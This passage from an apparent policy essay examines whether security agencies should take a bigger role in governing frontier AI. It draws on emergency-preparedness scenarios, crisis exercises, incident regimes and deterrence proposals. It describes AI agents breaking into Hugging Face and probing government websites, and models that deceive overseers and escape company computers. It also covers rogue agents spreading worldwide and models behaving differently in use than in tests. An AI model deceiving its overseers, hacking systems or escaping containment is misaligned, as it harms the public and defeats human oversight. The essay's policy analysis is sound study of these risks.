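| Congress provides trillions of dollars | With the project | Has not happened |
| A coalition of democracies to build superintelligence | With the project | Has not happened |
| AI rapidly improves its own successors | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Open |

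His most accurate predictions were about the technology. Two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he named autonomous hacking as one of the things that might frighten officials. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, but by the end of the summer agents had also probed US government websites. He was also right that officials would start to treat frontier AI as a matter for the security agencies.

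He expected the frightening demonstration to convince them that they had to take the lead, and so far it has not. The laboratories have not merged. Zvi reports that in November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public while it, OpenAI and Google were all releasing competing new models. He also expected people in Washington to ask whether America needs a Manhattan Project for AI. That question came up within months of his essay, but Congress has not funded such a project.

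Calls for a takeover have come from people Aschenbrenner did not have in mind. In November 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman urged the American left to seize the AI companies (Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). One of his complaints is that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner wanted.

His prediction about Chinese theft is hard to judge. Axios quotes him as expecting key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Jeremie and Edouard Harris claim that such theft had already happened. Their evidence is weak, but skilled spying may leave no evidence. He also thought that the discovery of Chinese spying might set off the project, but no public discovery has done so.

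Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project is so loosely worded that it could be hard to prove wrong. He writes of a project "in some form" and says that it need not involve nationalization. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, nevertheless calls it a call for the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history, which makes the forecast look further from coming true than it is. On a generous reading, the Pentagon's contracts and the NSA's reviews of new models might already count as the project's beginnings. But Aschenbrenner also predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and nothing like that has happened in public.

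A play-money prediction market, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, resolves to yes only if a US government project meets a list of conditions drawn from his essay, one of which is that at least 200 people on the core research team move to a secure site. In January 2025 its users put the chance at 35%. That seems too high now. The government would have to take over or merge companies worth trillions of dollars, under a president who opposes regulating them. Supply chains are another obstacle. Harris and Harris warn that a project built with existing components could have Chinese devices for spying or sabotage hidden in its data centres, and that moving the supply chains to America would take years.

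His forecast runs to the end of 2028, and he expected the government to be late and clumsy. Two years is enough time for a project to start, since the Army took over the atomic bomb programme within a year of the decision to pursue it at full scale. If AI is as powerful as he expected by the end of 2028 and the government still has no project, both he and the sceptic will have been wrong about the government, because both assume that the state steps in when the danger is real.

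## Would deeper involvement by security agencies reduce the danger?

Security agencies know how to catch spies and respond to attacks, and AI companies need help with both. But they could also speed up an arms race and hide its failures from outsiders. Whether their involvement would reduce the danger depends largely on how they would behave in a crisis, which researchers have studied using hypothetical crises.

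### Preparing for an AI emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether the US government could cope with an AI threat that left it little time to act. They worked through three scenarios:

- A company uses a new model to automate its own research, which speeds up about tenfold. Tests suggest that the model can almost deceive its overseers and break out of the company's computers. The safety team asks for a pause, but managers refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Before long the company has lost control.
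- The developer of an equally powerful model does pause. While it works on safeguards, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and carries on without any.
- A company publishes the weights of a model that can help to design pathogens. Within months somebody finds a cheap way round its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model.

The officials in the first two scenarios have heard that AI might improve itself until nobody can control it, but they prioritize China and misuse. The same was broadly true of officials in Washington two years later. Scenarios like these can reveal missing plans and powers, but they can't show how likely the events are. Wasil and his co-authors say that a threat only has to be plausible to be worth planning for.

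They found gaps at every stage. President Biden's order, then in force, required companies to report safety test results, but not a worrying ability that engineers noticed by chance. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. Once somebody has stolen or published a model's weights, the government has few options.

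In the loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the model's development, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. But no existing US law clearly lets officials stop a training run because it is dangerous. If the company did not agree to stop, officials might spend those 48 hours in a legal dispute with it.

The government has lost some ground since 2024, because Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule. Other recommendations have made partial progress:

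| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular official interviews with laboratory staff | No public programme |
| A hotline with trained staff | Officials are building a system for laboratories to report incidents |
| Resident inspectors in laboratories | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but the government has no resident inspectors |
| An emergency preparedness office | A White House task force without statutory authority |
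| Plans and drills for particular emergencies | Planning is part of the task force's job, but it has published no plan |
| Protection of model weights | Voluntary partnerships with the NSA and other agencies |
| Fast communication with other countries | The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel |

Most of these measures still depend on companies cooperating. They would help least with the managers in the first scenario, who know about the danger and continue anyway.

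### A mandatory incident regime

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a law that would rely less on goodwill. Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. The regime would work as follows:

1. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case". This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim might be that it cannot help a programmer with no hacking experience to attack a power grid.
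2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt.
3. The developer tells a government agency about an incident immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest.
4. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency response, for example by helping electricity companies to restore power.
5. The agency can investigate the cause, with access to the company's documents and the model, including some of its inner workings.
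6. It can then order every relevant developer to fix the weakness, not just the company that had the incident.

The nuclear industry already works in a similar way. In 2024 an American power company had to report that a backup containment system had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Investigators can learn from such near misses before a disaster happens. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed inspectors permanently at every plant.

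Ortega's definition would also save time, because a company that has already written down what its model cannot do should quickly notice when the model does it. But developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, since each claim adds something they might have to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could check the cases before release and insist on broad claims about each major danger.

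A bigger weakness is that the regime covers only models that the public can use. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test, so OpenAI would not have had to report it. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of case for models they use internally. Judging by the break-ins of 2026, a regime without that extension would miss the incidents that matter most for loss of control.

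### Crisis exercises

RAND has rehearsed AI crises with officials and analysts. Girven, who works on the programme, counts 52 exercises in about a year, based on nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which four groups played the president's senior security advisers. They learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

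The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If an AI system was acting by itself, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

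Many of them doubted that the government could respond effectively to a rogue AI system. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, backup systems for essential services, and a private line to Beijing set up in advance. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel about a year later but have not yet settled what it is for.

These results are suggestive at best. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and one of the four groups had only one such official. In the second half, the organizers also told everyone that AI agents were responsible, so the exercise can't show how long real agencies would take to work that out, or whether they would first retaliate against China.

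European officials struggled with a less extreme crisis in simulations. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating that instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge the danger, so they had to rely on the developer's account.

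In the story, the government had paid for FlowGPT's development, so acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. A state that becomes a partner in building AI could face the same conflict. However, Shamir and colleagues report that public funding could give governments leverage to demand more information from developers.

Other exercises have covered misuse. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report running ten exercises with 119 participants, in which a virus designed by AI was accidentally released and caused a pandemic. Some governments have helped organize such events. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

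### Stopping a system that has escaped

RAND's study of loss of control for the British government also found that nobody had set a clear threshold for declaring an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that firewalls and similar defences may not be enough to contain an AI system that is out of control. Containment could also come too late if the system has already gained control of many computers. Testing may not give enough warning, because a model can behave differently in use than it did in tests.

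*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It considers three extreme measures: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and sending specialized AI programs to hunt the system. It concludes that none is likely to be reliable. The explosions could start a nuclear war, an internet shutdown would cripple essential services and probably be incomplete, and the hunting programs might themselves get out of control.

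Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such scenarios. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which might work if officials acted before the system had copied itself elsewhere. His findings suggest that security agencies can do far more good before an escape than after one, so an agency that waits for proof of an escape may have no good options left.

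### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal would have security agencies stop dangerous AI projects abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

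They reason that a state racing to build superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system, and could use the system to dominate its rivals if it kept control. The rivals lose in both cases, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by secretly disrupting the training or physically damaging the data centres. A state that expects sabotage will not make an open bid for dominance.

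Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly how the AI powers relate to each other, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, states would tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them. They would also keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

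The threat works only if each state can tell how close its rival is to a dangerous system. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether they can. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model training inside it. A government that misjudges its rival's progress may act too late or attack a project that was never a threat.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence. One difference is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the rival has done any harm. Sabotage might also only delay a project if the researchers and copies of the weights survive. Bombing a rival's data centres may also start a war, which deterrence is supposed to prevent.

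In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an irreversible lead. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so governments should make the threats as stable as they can. This is a good answer to people who think governments can simply reject deterrence, though it doesn't make a rival's progress any easier to see. Transparency would help, but two governments that trust each other enough to open their data centres might also be able to agree on limits, which would be safer than threatening each other.

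Deterrence gives states a selfish reason to oppose a rival's reckless project, even if they care little about humanity as a whole. But it would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which came from commercial tests, not a bid for world domination. It could also make such accidents more dangerous, because a break-in at a Chinese data centre might look like the start of the sabotage that deterrence threatens.

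### The case that security framing feeds a race

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, the researcher Gideon Futerman argues that Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project helps bring one about, because it describes superintelligence as a contest between democracies and China, which makes a crash programme look necessary and a pause look like surrender. Futerman draws on Nathan Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure.

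Futerman and Corin Katzke developed the point in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. These assumptions make a race attractive, but they argue that under the same assumptions a race is extremely dangerous, for three reasons. A rival that expects to lose has a reason to attack first. Haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of the system. Even if the winner keeps control, whoever commands the system could escape the checks of a liberal democracy.

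Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to consider attacking. They see that threat as a reason not to race at all, while Hendrycks and colleagues think it could keep the peace.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer to stop building the system if it could be sure that the other would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by building it even if the other had stopped.

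Whether a leader would keep an agreement to stop depends on how likely and how bad the leader thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader scores winning the race at 100, an agreement to stop at 50 and a catastrophe at 0. If the leader thinks that even the winner faces a 30% chance of catastrophe, going on alone has an expected score of 70, so the leader would break the agreement. If the chance is 60%, the expected score is only 40, and the leader would rather keep the agreement as long as the rival did. The turning point is 50%. If the leader thinks human extinction is far worse and scores the catastrophe at −100, the turning point falls to 25%.

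A leader who finds the warnings about extinction alarmist would put the risk well below either figure. Katzke and Futerman's argument can therefore persuade only governments that have already accepted much of the danger, and the US government has not. Katzke also co-wrote the 2024 study of emergency preparedness, so someone can oppose a race and still want security agencies ready for an AI crisis.

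Some evidence suggests that treating AI as a security issue makes officials less careful. Hegseth, for example, accepted "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. But companies were racing each other before governments took much interest, so keeping security agencies out would not end that race, although it might remove one of the excuses for it.

### Lower standards and less scrutiny

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have replaced established risk thresholds with vague standards of their own, and have used talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify it. Engineers normally judge a dangerous machine against a risk threshold, the highest chance of failure that society will tolerate. Aviation regulators, for example,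 expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. With vaguer standards, the armed forces may adopt AI models that would fail the tests for older military systems.

Khlaaf and West consider existential risk from AI speculative, so people who fear extinction will not accept their whole argument. But their warning about standards doesn't depend on whether they are right about that risk. A general-purpose model that nobody fully understands is hard to hold to a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and an official in a hurry has a reason to drop the limit. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet the established standards, and defence agencies could still use systems that met them.

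Hobson and Corry warn that security language can also hide whose interests a policy serves. For example, a government could bomb a competitor's data centre to preserve its own lead and claim to have saved the world from a rogue AI system. If the evidence was secret, other countries could not easily check this.

Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers discovered some of the break-ins of 2026 and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They would be much less likely to manage either with a classified project. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking ability or a laboratory's weaknesses would help attackers. But secrecy can hide an accident from the people it has endangered, as it did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

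A government with sole control of superintelligence might also be hard to remove. Aschenbrenner trusts the state more than a company partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. But if AI did the work of soldiers and intelligence analysts, fewer people would be able to refuse. Wasil and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that a company's leaders could use a powerful model to overthrow the government. Spreading the technology among several companies makes a takeover by any one of them harder, but it creates more places where someone could lose control of it.

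### What only states can do

Supporters of deeper government involvement can reply that a company acting alone cannot solve these problems. For example, in the 2024 theft scenario, a careful developer paused, but that protected nobody once a foreign state had its model. Wasil and colleagues conclude that civilian companies could not manage theft and competitive pressure by themselves if their models could rapidly improve AI. They suggest a secure national or international project, but warn that a race with China could still leave scientists too little time to make AI safe.

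A state can also restrict every company in the country at once, so that none has to worry about domestic competitors that keep going while it holds back. Only governments can sign treaties, and their intelligence agencies can help check that other countries comply, as American and Soviet spy satellites did for nuclear arms agreements.

This is a strong case for government involvement, but only part of it supports involving security agencies. They are clearly the right bodies to catch foreign spies and watch a rival's data centres, but a civilian regulator can set rules for companies, as the European Commission does. Ortega modelled the incident regime on the bodies that oversee nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The emergency office that Wasil and his co-authors want would resemble the White House's office for pandemics.

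A civilian regulator with enough power may not arrive in time. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a survey of 24 American experts in early 2025, which suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The survey came before the break-ins of 2026, but Congress still has not passed a comprehensive law. By contrast, the commerce secretary forced Anthropic's models off the market in June using only a letter and a national security law. People who object to security powers have to compare them with the likely alternative, which in the United States is mostly voluntary promises.

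### Where the two sides differ

Part of the disagreement is about how a country would use a lead in AI. Aschenbrenner hopes it would use some of the lead to work on safety, while Futerman expects the habits of a race to continue. Aschenbrenner's view would have more support if a government delayed its own model, or one it badly wanted to use, because nobody could show that people would stay in control of it. The US government is not publicly known to have done this. It blocked Fable 5, but over misuse rather than loss of control.

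The two sides also disagree about whether rivals can check on each other. If they can, an agreement to stop is more attractive than racing or sabotage. Otherwise, being ahead looks safer, and even a leader who would prefer an agreement has little reason to trust one. Deterrence also requires detection, since a state that cannot detect a forbidden training run will not know when to sabotage it. A treaty has the advantage that it can allow inspections.

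The answer also depends on how soon a system that nobody can stop could be built. If it may be only a year or two away, governments will have to rely largely on the agencies and laws they already have. If it is decades away, they can build a civilian regulator with its own experts and give security agencies a narrower role. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can therefore support emergency powers that would seem reckless to someone who expects it in 2060.

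Some measures make sense on either view. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Backup systems for electricity and banking fit that aim. They would be useful after an attack by China, criminals or an escaped AI system, and a rival would have little reason to see them as a threat.
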